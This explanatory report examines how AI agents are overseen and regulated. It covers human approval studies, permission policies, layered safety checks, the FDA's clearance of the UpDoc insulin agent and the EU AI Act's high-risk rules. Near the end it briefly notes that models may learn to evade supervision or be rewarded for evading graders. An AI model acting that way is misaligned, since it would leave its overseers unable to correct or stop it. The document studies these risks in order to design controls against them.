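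| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they might be less alert at work, where such requests are rare.

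Letting people set rules in advance did not help in Yan's study, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Participants who approved every action separately blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, while those who first wrote their own rules blocked 40%. The rule-writers had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions the agent asked about. Some of these actions were probably welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, but they also included reading private messages.

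People also turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a system should not treat it as a lasting preference.

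These results are a good reason to ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The bank could also estimate its reviewers' failure rate by occasionally inserting a refund it knows to be wrong and counting how often they miss it.

### The permission dilemma

The refund agent's four tools form six pairs, so an employee could quickly decide which pairs to forbid. Thirty tools form 435 pairs, and the roughly 600 tools in the tests of Sapien form about 180,000 pairs and nearly 36 million groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but whether a combination is harmful often depends on the task. For example, reading a customer's records and then sending an email would be a leak in one task but required in another.

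The bank could keep its policy short by forbidding everything it has not expressly allowed. This would give a strong guarantee, but the agent could do only the allowed tasks. Alternatively, the bank could write a few broad rules for the four categories in Yan's study: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Such rules would also cover tools that don't exist yet. But useful agents sometimes need to do all four, so the rules must allow some harmful actions, block ordinary work or refer decisions to a person.

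Each new permission therefore adds cases that the policy has to distinguish. A fully general agent would need a policy for every task anyone might give it, which is the same problem that made its hazard analysis impossible to finish. A tightly limited agent avoids this problem but is no longer general in use.

The dilemma is weaker for limits that do not depend on the task, such as a cap on total spending, but these only restrict how much damage an agent can do.

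### One model in many roles

A company could instead use one general-purpose model in many narrow agents. The bank might have one agent for refunds, another for lost cards and a third for changes of address, each with its own tools, rules and tests. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a specific role can itself remove hazards. For example, a medical advice system doesn't need to query its model about how to make chemical weapons, and its designers can make sure it can't.

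This is a strong reply for an organisation that can list the tasks it needs done. The model's general ability makes each new agent cheaper to build, and the bank doesn't have to specify everything the model can do. But it must still specify each role, and retest them all if it replaces the model.

Requests that need more than one role are harder. When a customer dies, the family may need the bank to close accounts, refund fees and write to a lender. If a coordinating agent can call on every role, it has in effect all their permissions. The bank would need rules for the combinations, or an employee to carry the case from one role to the next. A request that fits no role must also go to an employee. The bank can therefore use a general-purpose model widely, but can assess it only as a collection of narrow agents.

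### Three checks at three times

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Saddek Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover everything that matters, because the information needed arrives at different times. Their example is a care robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

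| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Whether the plan fits the request and the rules | Rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | After observation, before movement | Whether the surroundings are ones in which the robot may act | Blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | During movement | Whether the movement itself is safe | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

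Two runs may have the same plan even though Room 15 is free in one and in use in the other. A check that has only the plan must treat both runs alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. A check that also has information about the surroundings can fail in the same way, because someone may step in front of the robot in one run and not in the other.

Each layer has a contract, which states what the layer assumes and what it guarantees with a certain probability. The user layer's guarantee supplies the operational layer's assumption, and the operational layer's guarantee supplies the functional layer's. Suppose the layers may fail on at most 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% of tasks. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the three, so

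P(safe) ≥ 1 − (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.001) = 0.984

The whole system is therefore safe on at least 98.4% of tasks. This calculation does not assume that the layers fail independently, because the most tasks go wrong when the layers' failures never coincide.

If engineers know how well each layer performs on the tasks that earlier layers have handled correctly, they can calculate the exact figure:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

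Here U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers meet their guarantees. With illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the simple bound for the robot is 77%. If filtering out bad plans raised the later layers' rates to 94% and 96%, the exact figure would be 85.7%. One weak layer limits the bound even when the others improve. If the operational layer fell to 75%, the simple bound would drop to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% would raise it only to 73%.

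Obtaining the probabilities is harder than combining them. Under the 3/n rule, supporting allowances of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% would take about 300, 600 and 3,000 trials without a failure. With 95% confidence in each result, confidence in the combined claim could be as low as 85%, because any of the three could be wrong. The rule also applies only to independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones. Bensalem and colleagues know of no statistical method that handles this dependence when the layers are of different kinds and can fail together because they share a model.

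Bensalem and colleagues name two other gaps. A contract's guarantee no longer holds once its assumption fails, so they want guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions change. This would require a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, which does not yet exist. The design also covers only one agent. For systems with several agents, they suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person.

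They regard safety training for models as a useful complement to separate certification, but doubt that it can replace it. They would prefer absolute guarantees where these are achievable, but consider them out of reach for a whole system with a variable model and imperfect sensors. They answer the objection that three checks take time by saying that the design is for agents that have time to deliberate. They concede that the design does not address usefulness.

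The case for three separate stages is convincing for a robot but weaker for a refund, because the bank's software should check the ledger and record the payment in one indivisible step. The operational and functional layers then nearly merge. The arithmetic also doesn't solve the problem of vague duties, since the user layer must establish that a plan matches what the person meant and breaks no ethical rule. Its failure rate means little unless people can agree on which plans were acceptable.

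### Reversible actions and checkable outputs

When the bank cannot guarantee a correct decision, it can favour actions it can undo. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, recommends letting agents take reversible steps freely within limits approved in advance, and holding irreversible ones until they have been checked. This avoids the delays and fatigue of checking everything.

It also requires knowing what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully undoing an action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A disclosure fails the last condition even if the agent deletes the message. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later work.

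Waghmare and Sufi provisionally sorted 536 agent tools into five classes. Of the 203 outside the most harmless class, 115, or 57%, fell into the least reversible one. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the mismatches were ratings of the tool as harder to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was especially rare. The bank can make some actions reversible itself, for example by holding each refund overnight before sending it.

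Smaller operating domains also help. For driverless cars, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit heavy traffic, while cameras and speed control might suit a motorway. A detector must reliably identify which conditions apply, and it needs assurance too. The bank has an easier task, because its ledger already records whether an account is personal or commercial and which country's rules apply.

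Finally, the bank can ask for outputs that are easier to check than to produce. If the agent concludes that a customer paid twice, the software could require the reference numbers of both charges and confirm that their dates, amounts and fee codes match. The agent still does the difficult work of understanding the complaint, but a mistake at this step can no longer cause a wrong payment. If the customer instead says that an employee promised over the phone to waive the fee, the ledger has no record to check the claim against, so the complaint should go to someone who can listen to the call.

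## What has the US medical regulator accepted?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025. The software, made by a Californian company of the same name, talks to adults with type 2 diabetes by voice or text and tells them how much insulin to take. Software that adjusts insulin between appointments often has only the patient's word to go on, and the patient needs an answer the same day. In June 2026, the company announced clearance of what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models (UpDoc, 2026).

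### A conversation around a dose calculator

According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc has a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients and a cloud application made up of a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. The Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, asks patients about their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and whether they took their insulin. The cloud application then calculates the dose. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software cleared, infers in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the Clinical Service does this with conventional code.

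The patient's clinician sets up a treatment plan in advance. It specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood sugar, the rules for adjusting the dose, and what the patient should do about high or low blood sugar.

The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes further limits. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, though the clinician can choose a different limit. The dose can go up only once every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

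This is similar to the fixed workflow the bank could use for refunds. Nothing a patient says can make the calculator exceed the clinician's maximum.

### Clearance by comparison

UpDoc went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The earlier product was Hygieia's d-Nav, which also calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Both belong to a legal category that the FDA named after calculators of lung function.

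UpDoc's makers did no clinical testing for the submission. They provided software and cybersecurity tests, a risk analysis, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product without making dangerous mistakes. Because a wrong insulin dose can seriously harm a patient, the software documentation had to meet the FDA's requirements for a "major level of concern".

The comparison with d-Nav is reasonable for the dose calculation, since both products calculate the next dose from recent readings and a target. It is less informative about the conversation, because patients type their data into d-Nav on a keypad. Years of safe use would therefore be little evidence of how well another product interprets speech.

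Neither the FDA's summary nor the company's mentions a language model. Innolitics points out that the public record also omits the model's version, prompts and settings. According to news reports from 2024, UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. UpDoc's founders led a randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin at Stanford, but the trial ended in December 2022, before GPT-4 came out.

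The usability studies covered the critical tasks for the product's new features, which presumably include talking to the agent. The FDA published no figure for how often the agent records an answer correctly, though its reviewers may have seen more than it released. The clearance shows that the FDA will accept a conversational interface to a fixed calculation, but other companies can't tell from it how reliable the conversation has to be.

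### What can go wrong before the calculation

Suppose a clinician's plan starts a patient on 20 units of insulin a day and raises the dose by 10% if the average of the last three fasting readings is above 130. The patient's last two readings were 126 and 128. The table shows some mistakes a conversation service could make even when the calculator works perfectly.

| What the patient reports | What the service records | Result |
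|---|---|---|
| A fasting reading of 115 | 150, because "fifteen" sounded like "fifty" | The average is 135 instead of 123, and the dose rises to 22 units |
| A reading of 170 after dinner | A fasting reading of 170 | The average is 141, and the dose rises to 22 units |
| "I woke up sweating and shaking, but I'm fine now" | No symptoms | The software does not lock, although these are signs of low blood sugar |
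| "I took it most days" | Every dose taken | The software blames high readings on too small a dose, when the patient had skipped some |

A check for impossible values would reject a reading of 1,150 but accept one of 150. The 20% limit reduces the harm from a single mistake, but four consecutive 20% increases would double the dose unless it reached the clinician's maximum first. UpDoc can also receive readings directly from a glucose meter, which avoids the first two mistakes, but a meter can't record symptoms such as waking up shaking.

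Innolitics therefore considers the main risk to be that the language model extracts or passes on the wrong facts, rather than that it invents a dose. A company could measure this risk by having people check what the service recorded in a sample of conversations. Under the 3/n rule, it would need about 3,000 conversations in which patients mentioned a symptom, with none missed, to claim that the service misses fewer than one in 1,000. Reading the data back to the patient would help with wrong numbers but less with omissions, because patients may not notice that something is missing.

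### Changes approved in advance

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. Under US law, a company can make the changes described in such a plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. UpDoc's covers five kinds of change:

- default settings and clinical definitions, such as the largest dose a clinician can set or the list of symptoms that suggest low blood sugar
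- newly approved types of insulin
- additional dosing features, such as adjusting for the carbohydrates in a meal
- the interface, including translation into Spanish or Mandarin
- new ways of entering data, such as voice commands or readings from another device

Every change must leave the core clinical decisions unaltered and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same data and plan always produce the same dose. Engineers can therefore rerun old cases after a change and compare the results exactly. The plan requires the new version to pass every automated test. Data imported from a new source must exactly match what the patient would have entered by hand, with no unit conversion errors.

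This standard suits a calculator but would be hard to apply to a language model, whose output can vary. None of the five categories mentions replacing a language model. To switch to a new one, UpDoc would have to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, make a new submission. Translating a menu is a minor change, but an agent that also talks with patients in Mandarin may misunderstand them in new ways.

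### The risk grid in the discussion paper

The FDA considered generative AI more directly in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the agency says on the paper's web page that it has not addressed whether the ideas would need new legal powers. It asked for comments by 19 October.

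The paper proposes a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts, which ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to do something, to acting on its own with or without a clinician's supervision. The other is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a clinician is less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one.

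A conversation can move across the grid. A patient might begin by asking what insulin does and end by asking whether to skip tonight's dose. The FDA would therefore assess realistic conversations as a whole. Crowell & Moring note that the FDA is also concerned that some users can't recognise a wrong answer. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as less directive.

UpDoc gives advice on adjusting long-acting insulin, which the FDA places high on the grid. But the grid is for generative functions, and UpDoc's dose comes from a fixed calculation. An assessor could therefore place the whole product high on the grid or assess only the conversation. Even an assessor who assesses only the conversation should consider the dose, because a missed symptom can lead to a wrong dose.

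Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies larger gaps. The FDA does not explain how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its three existing classes of device. It also leaves open which generative products count as medical devices. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors. In 2024 the company added a generative feature that offers wellness recommendations based on users' data, and said it didn't have to submit the feature to the FDA first.

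### Assessing software somewhat like a doctor

The FDA acknowledges that its usual approach to software, which relies on testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may be impractical when users can type anything. It is considering a "competency-based" approach, modelled loosely on how clinicians qualify. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning rather than every possible case, and other doctors then supervise the new doctor's work.

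The idea came partly from Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard. In March they argued that the existing framework for devices was poorly suited to generative AI, and proposed regular assessments and supervised practice (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Google develops medical AI, so it has an interest in how the FDA regulates it.

In the FDA's version, the company would first test its product on standard tests, or benchmarks, for safety, clinical skill and how well both hold up under different conditions. The tests would cover the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and interface, not just the model. Testers might describe the same symptom in many ways, use different dialects, or try to manipulate the software into giving advice outside its purpose. Sending every patient to hospital would also count as a failure.

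The company would then confirm the results in clinical settings. Innolitics lists five methods, in increasing order of rigour and of how much they expose patients to the product:

1. Run the software on records of past patients.
2. Run it alongside normal care, but hide its output from those providing the care. This is called shadow deployment.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
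5. Conduct a prospective study, in which researchers follow patients who use it.

The first two methods work better for software that reads X-rays than for software that holds conversations. A recording of a patient talking to a nurse contains answers to the nurse's questions, but the agent might have asked different ones. Actors can respond to whatever the agent asks, but they know which symptoms they are meant to have, while real patients may be confused or embarrassed.

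Companies would also need a standard to compare the results with. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician. According to WSGR, a law firm, the agency also asks whether products should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be a long wait or nothing. This choice could decide whether a product passes, because an agent that performs worse than a specialist might still help someone who can't see one.

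### Objections to the comparison with doctors

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to broad claims of "competency" because they might suggest that a product has general, human-like ability. The Chamber wants the FDA to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The disagreement is partly about the term, because the FDA would choose the tests according to each product's intended use. But the Chamber is right that a high overall score could hide a serious weakness, since an agent might answer every question about treatment guidelines correctly and still fail to recognise a patient who needs urgent care.

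A good exam result is also weaker evidence about a model than about a doctor, partly because examiners have less experience of models. A language model may also have seen a published test during training. The FDA recognises this second problem, and that tests lose their value once most products get nearly full marks. Secret test data would help, and the agency asks whether independent organisations could hold it.

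There is also a legal objection. US states license doctors, and a state board can question or suspend a doctor, while the FDA clears products for stated uses. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the new approach would require dramatic changes to how the agency reviews devices, and almost certainly new legislation.

The comparison is still useful for organising tests. It would be more worrying if passing them became a reason to approve untested uses.

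### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in its patients or the model. The agency asks whether other AI agents could do some of this work, and how to evaluate them.

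Innolitics, which sells services to companies that would benefit from the trade, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also acknowledges that companies would save money before they had any revenue.

Monitoring works well for common faults but poorly for rare, serious ones. Suppose an agent misses a dangerous symptom in one conversation in 10,000, and clinicians review 500 random conversations a month. They would have about a 5% chance of finding such a case in any month and would need 20 months on average to find the first. If the product handled 100,000 conversations a month, about 200 patients would have been at risk by then. The company could find cases sooner by focusing on conversations followed by a hospital visit, but only if hospitals shared that information.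 For insulin, the company therefore needs good evidence about missed symptoms before release.

The manufacturers' trade group AdvaMed also opposed uniform monitoring requirements for AI devices in comments on an earlier FDA request, MedTech Dive reported. It warned that new rules duplicating existing ones could harm safety and innovation.

### When a supplier changes the model

Many medical products will rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and may update at any time. Covington reports that the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. A contract might require the supplier to keep the old version available until the manufacturer has tested the new one. The manufacturer could also run the same tests every night to catch unannounced changes, as Innolitics has proposed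 since 2024.

Manufacturers also know little about how suppliers built their models. The FDA suggests that suppliers could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file". The file might describe the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and how the supplier announces updates. With the supplier's permission, a manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own submission without seeing the confidential details.

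A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that each manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. This fits the approach of approving one bounded use at a time. A master file could also spare the FDA from reviewing the same facts about a model in dozens of submissions, but the FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose those facts. A supplier that earns most of its revenue outside healthcare may not want to promise advance notice of every update.

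### Questions about agents

The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents, and notes that some may not be medical devices. For those that are, it suggests additional tests of whether an agent keeps its plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. It also asks whether agents need other evaluation or oversight.

These tests would suit an agent that could book a blood test, read the result and change a prescription. In its June announcement, UpDoc describes a product that adjusts a patient's insulin within limits approved by a doctor, triggers a follow-up test and records everything in the patient's file. The December clearance documents cover only insulin management. When the announcement came out, Innolitics was unsure whether it referred to that clearance or a newer one the FDA had not yet published, but by August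 Innolitics cited the December clearance as its example of a cleared language-model product.

### Comments and later clearances

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and medical technology companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

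The Chamber supports the general idea of the grid but wants clearer criteria for placing products on it, because two companies might otherwise classify similar products differently. It also warns that if requirements jump sharply at a boundary, companies will design products to fall just below it instead of making them safer. It opposes treating every product for patients as higher-risk, since a tool that prepares someone for their next appointment is quite different from one that recommends changing a dose immediately.

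Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports an FDA official as saying that the agency's goal is formal guidance. This could take years. According to Covington, the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but issued the main guidance several years later. In the meantime, the FDA developed policy through individual decisions, approving early change plans from 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised them. UpDoc's clearance may influence later applications in the same way, although it leaves open how to test the language model.

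In 2026 the FDA also gave "breakthrough" status to at least two generative products that draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. This status can speed up development and FDA review, but it doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

The FDA cleared another insulin product in September. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) describes an app that uses data from a continuous glucose sensor to recommend doses to adults with type 2 diabetes. Unlike with UpDoc, a clinician does not have to enter the initial insulin settings. Nor does anyone have to approve each recommendation. MODI therefore requires less involvement from clinicians than UpDoc, but it apparently does not depend on understanding a conversation, since the company's announcement does not mention a language model.

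The same month, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia joining the initiative. The December clearance would not cover a system that chose treatments itself, because it lets UpDoc give insulin instructions only under a plan that a clinician has set.

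## What does the EU AI Act require of general-purpose agents?

Like the FDA, the European Union's AI Act assesses a system for a stated use, but the Act covers employers, banks and public offices as well as hospitals. It bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its other obligations only to "high-risk" systems.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to being classified as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product, as it does for many medical devices. The second covers specific uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and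 justice and democratic processes.

Whether an agent is high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. The system's design does not matter, and "agent" is not a legal category in the Act. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same kind of agent can face the full high-risk rules when it screens CVs but only transparency duties when it summarises meeting notes.

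The bank's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III does not list fee refunds. The bank would still have to tell customers they are dealing with AI, a duty that has applied since August 2026. If the bank let the same agent decide who qualifies for an overdraft, the agent would be assessing creditworthiness, which Annex III does list.

### What a high-risk provider must do

The provider is usually the company that develops the system or has someone develop it for its own brand. For a high-risk system, its main obligations are:

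- risk management throughout the system's life, covering health, safety and fundamental rights, and including misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee
- suitable data and detailed technical documentation
- automatic logs, so that people can trace what the system did
- human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, monitor it and stop it
- appropriate accuracy, robustness against errors, and cybersecurity

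The system must then pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider also has to declare that the system conforms, add the CE mark and register it in an EU database.

For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider may do the conformity assessment itself. A recruitment agent can therefore reach the market without any authority examining it, although national authorities can investigate later and order corrections. The Act also sets no maximum error rate, so the provider has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and justify its choice.

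Organisations that use high-risk systems have lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the systems. Some, including public authorities, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system. The Commission is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for this assessment, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### The presumption about general-purpose systems

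A provider that sells an agent for "any task" can fall under the high-risk rules even if it never names a high-risk use such as recruitment or credit scoring. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. This applies especially where the system is capable of such uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

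A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or advertising promote that use. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and that the standard may be hard to meet. Many providers advertise their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions.

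A provider that does not exclude any high-risk uses would have to meet the requirements for every one its agent could perform, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims. That would require a hazard analysis that cannot be completed in practice for a general-purpose agent. Most providers will probably exclude the high-risk uses listed in the Act, or sell separate products for some of them.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers who choose exclusion to enforce it technically as well as by contract. Technical enforcement is difficult for a broad agent. A provider could block connections to recruitment databases, but a user could still paste in 50 CVs and ask which applicant is best. To stop this, software would have to recognise the task from the text, and it would sometimes be wrong.

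The Commission has not yet settled the wording. It published the draft on 19 May 2026, and its summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), listed 23 July as the deadline for comments. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a company guide to the draft, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to a draft, so it is unclear whether the presumption will survive. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

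### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells an agent for office work that can read files, edit spreadsheets and send email. An employer gives it 400 job applications and asks it to rank the applicants and invite the top ten to interviews.

Ranking applicants is a high-risk use. The draft gives a very similar example, a tool that lists the "top 5 candidates". It counts as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a main input to their decisions. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not change the classification, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

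Who must meet the provider's obligations depends on how the seller described the agent. If the seller's materials said "for any office task" and excluded nothing, the seller was offering a high-risk system from the start, so it must meet those obligations. The same is true if its terms of service ruled out recruitment but its website showed the agent shortlisting applicants. If all its materials clearly excluded recruitment, an employer that uses the agent for recruitment has changed its purpose and becomes the provider.

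The employer would then have to document and assess software that it did not build and may be unable to inspect, which raises the question of how firms in the supply chain should share responsibility. Data Protection Report notes that an organisation can also become a provider by creating its own agent to sift CVs.

Many other hiring tasks are exempt. The high-risk rules do not apply to a system listed in Annex III if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment without influencing its outcome. The exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's likely performance at work. The European Commission applies these rules to recruitment as follows.

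| What the agent does | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arranges interview times | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Puts CV details into a searchable database | Exempt | It organises information without judging it |
| Checks a lawyer's membership in an official register | Exempt | It only confirms a fact |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's requirements | Exempt | The recruiter has already decided what the job needs |
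| Chooses the requirements itself | High-risk | Its choices can affect who gets the job |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | It evaluates people and influences who advances |
| Helps an applicant improve a CV | Not on the list | The applicant controls its use |

The office agent could do everything in the table, sometimes within an hour. The Commission would assess linked actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so the employer couldn't claim an exemption for the scheduling part of an agent that also ranks applicants. One paragraph of the draft seems to go further and deny the exemption to any component of an agentic system. That would be hard to justify for an agent that only books meeting rooms and interviews, and it conflicts with another paragraph that keeps the exemption for genuinely separable functions. The final version should resolve the conflict.

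The employer could use one agent with access only to calendars and another for ranking. Only the second would then need a conformity assessment, provided the two were really separate.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when assessed. The provider needs a new one after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, the provider can describe changes in advance in the technical documentation, and those changes do not count as substantial modifications. An FDA predetermined change control plan works in much the same way.

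Suppose a provider has assessed an agent that ranks applicants. The definition would probably apply like this:

| What happens | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the list of job titles, as it had planned and tested | No |
| A supplier replaces the model, and the new one ranks people with career breaks lower | Yes, if the provider had not planned for this |
| The agent remembers whom recruiters interviewed and starts to favour similar people | Yes, if this goes beyond the learning the provider planned and makes the rankings biased |
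| The provider starts selling the agent for choosing whom to dismiss | Yes, because the purpose is new |
| Different people start applying, and the agent makes more mistakes | Probably not, because the system has not changed, but the provider's monitoring should detect the problem |

The third case is behavioural drift, which is the hardest to notice because it happens without a released update. The provider must also decide how large a change has to be to affect compliance, and the Act sets no numerical threshold.

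Ferrario (2026) illustrates the problem in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* through the example of software that sorts emergency patients by priority. After an outbreak that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the software overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints. The hospital's engineers make their own changes through a separate interface. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists it is still the same system. Clinicians disagree, partly because the software's explanations have become useless, and they want a full reassessment.

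Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, its commitments such as fairness and accuracy, and the degree to which it meets those commitments. The triage software would fail this test unless its provider had planned for the changes. Under a strict reading, an unplanned improvement in accuracy might also create a new system. The Act seems more lenient because its test is whether the change affects compliance.

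In Ferrario's example, the provider has sold the software to twelve healthcare institutions. The Act itself gives no test for whether separate copies count as the same system, so it is unclear when evidence about one applies to another. Agents with memory make this harder to determine. If each employer's copy of the ranking agent learns from that employer's recruiters, a reassuring test result at one company may be weak evidence about the copies at others.

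### Drift that nobody can trace

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently comply with the Act, because each undocumented change in behaviour weakens the conformity assessment. A provider that can't work out what changed can't tell whether it had planned for the change or whether the agent still complies. It also can't show that its risk analysis and test results describe the agent now in use.

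This argument is persuasive, but it applies only to untraceable drift. The provider of the ranking agent could fix the model version, save every version of the agent's memory and log each tool call. It could also rerun the same 500 old applications every month and compare the rankings. These steps would help the provider detect drift and investigate the cause, though they would not prevent it.

The provider of a general-purpose agent has no comparable set of past cases that covers everything its customers do. Nannini and colleagues say a provider should begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That is feasible for the ranking agent, but the inventory could never be complete for an agent that can use any website.

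### Limiting privileges outside the model

The Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Nannini and colleagues argue that prompt instructions cannot meet this requirement for agents, so the software connecting an agent to its tools should make forbidden actions unavailable. For example, an agent that summarises email should have an interface that can read the inbox but cannot send or delete anything.

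They add that an agent should never have more access than the person it works for, and that providers should constrain open-ended tools such as code execution. Ideally, the agent would receive credentials only for the action it is about to take, as in AgentCap.

Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model to accept human oversight is not enough, and that the means of stopping the agent should be outside the model. A model's training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading supervision, and later training may accidentally reward the model for evading its graders. For irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a stranger, reviewing logs afterwards may be too late. The provider's risk analysis should determine which of these actions need approval beforehand.

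The Act does not prescribe this design, which is an interpretation of its general requirements. If authorities accept that interpretation, an enforcement layer would help a provider show compliance, but it would cover only some of the requirements. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey that found current defences do not stop agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold.

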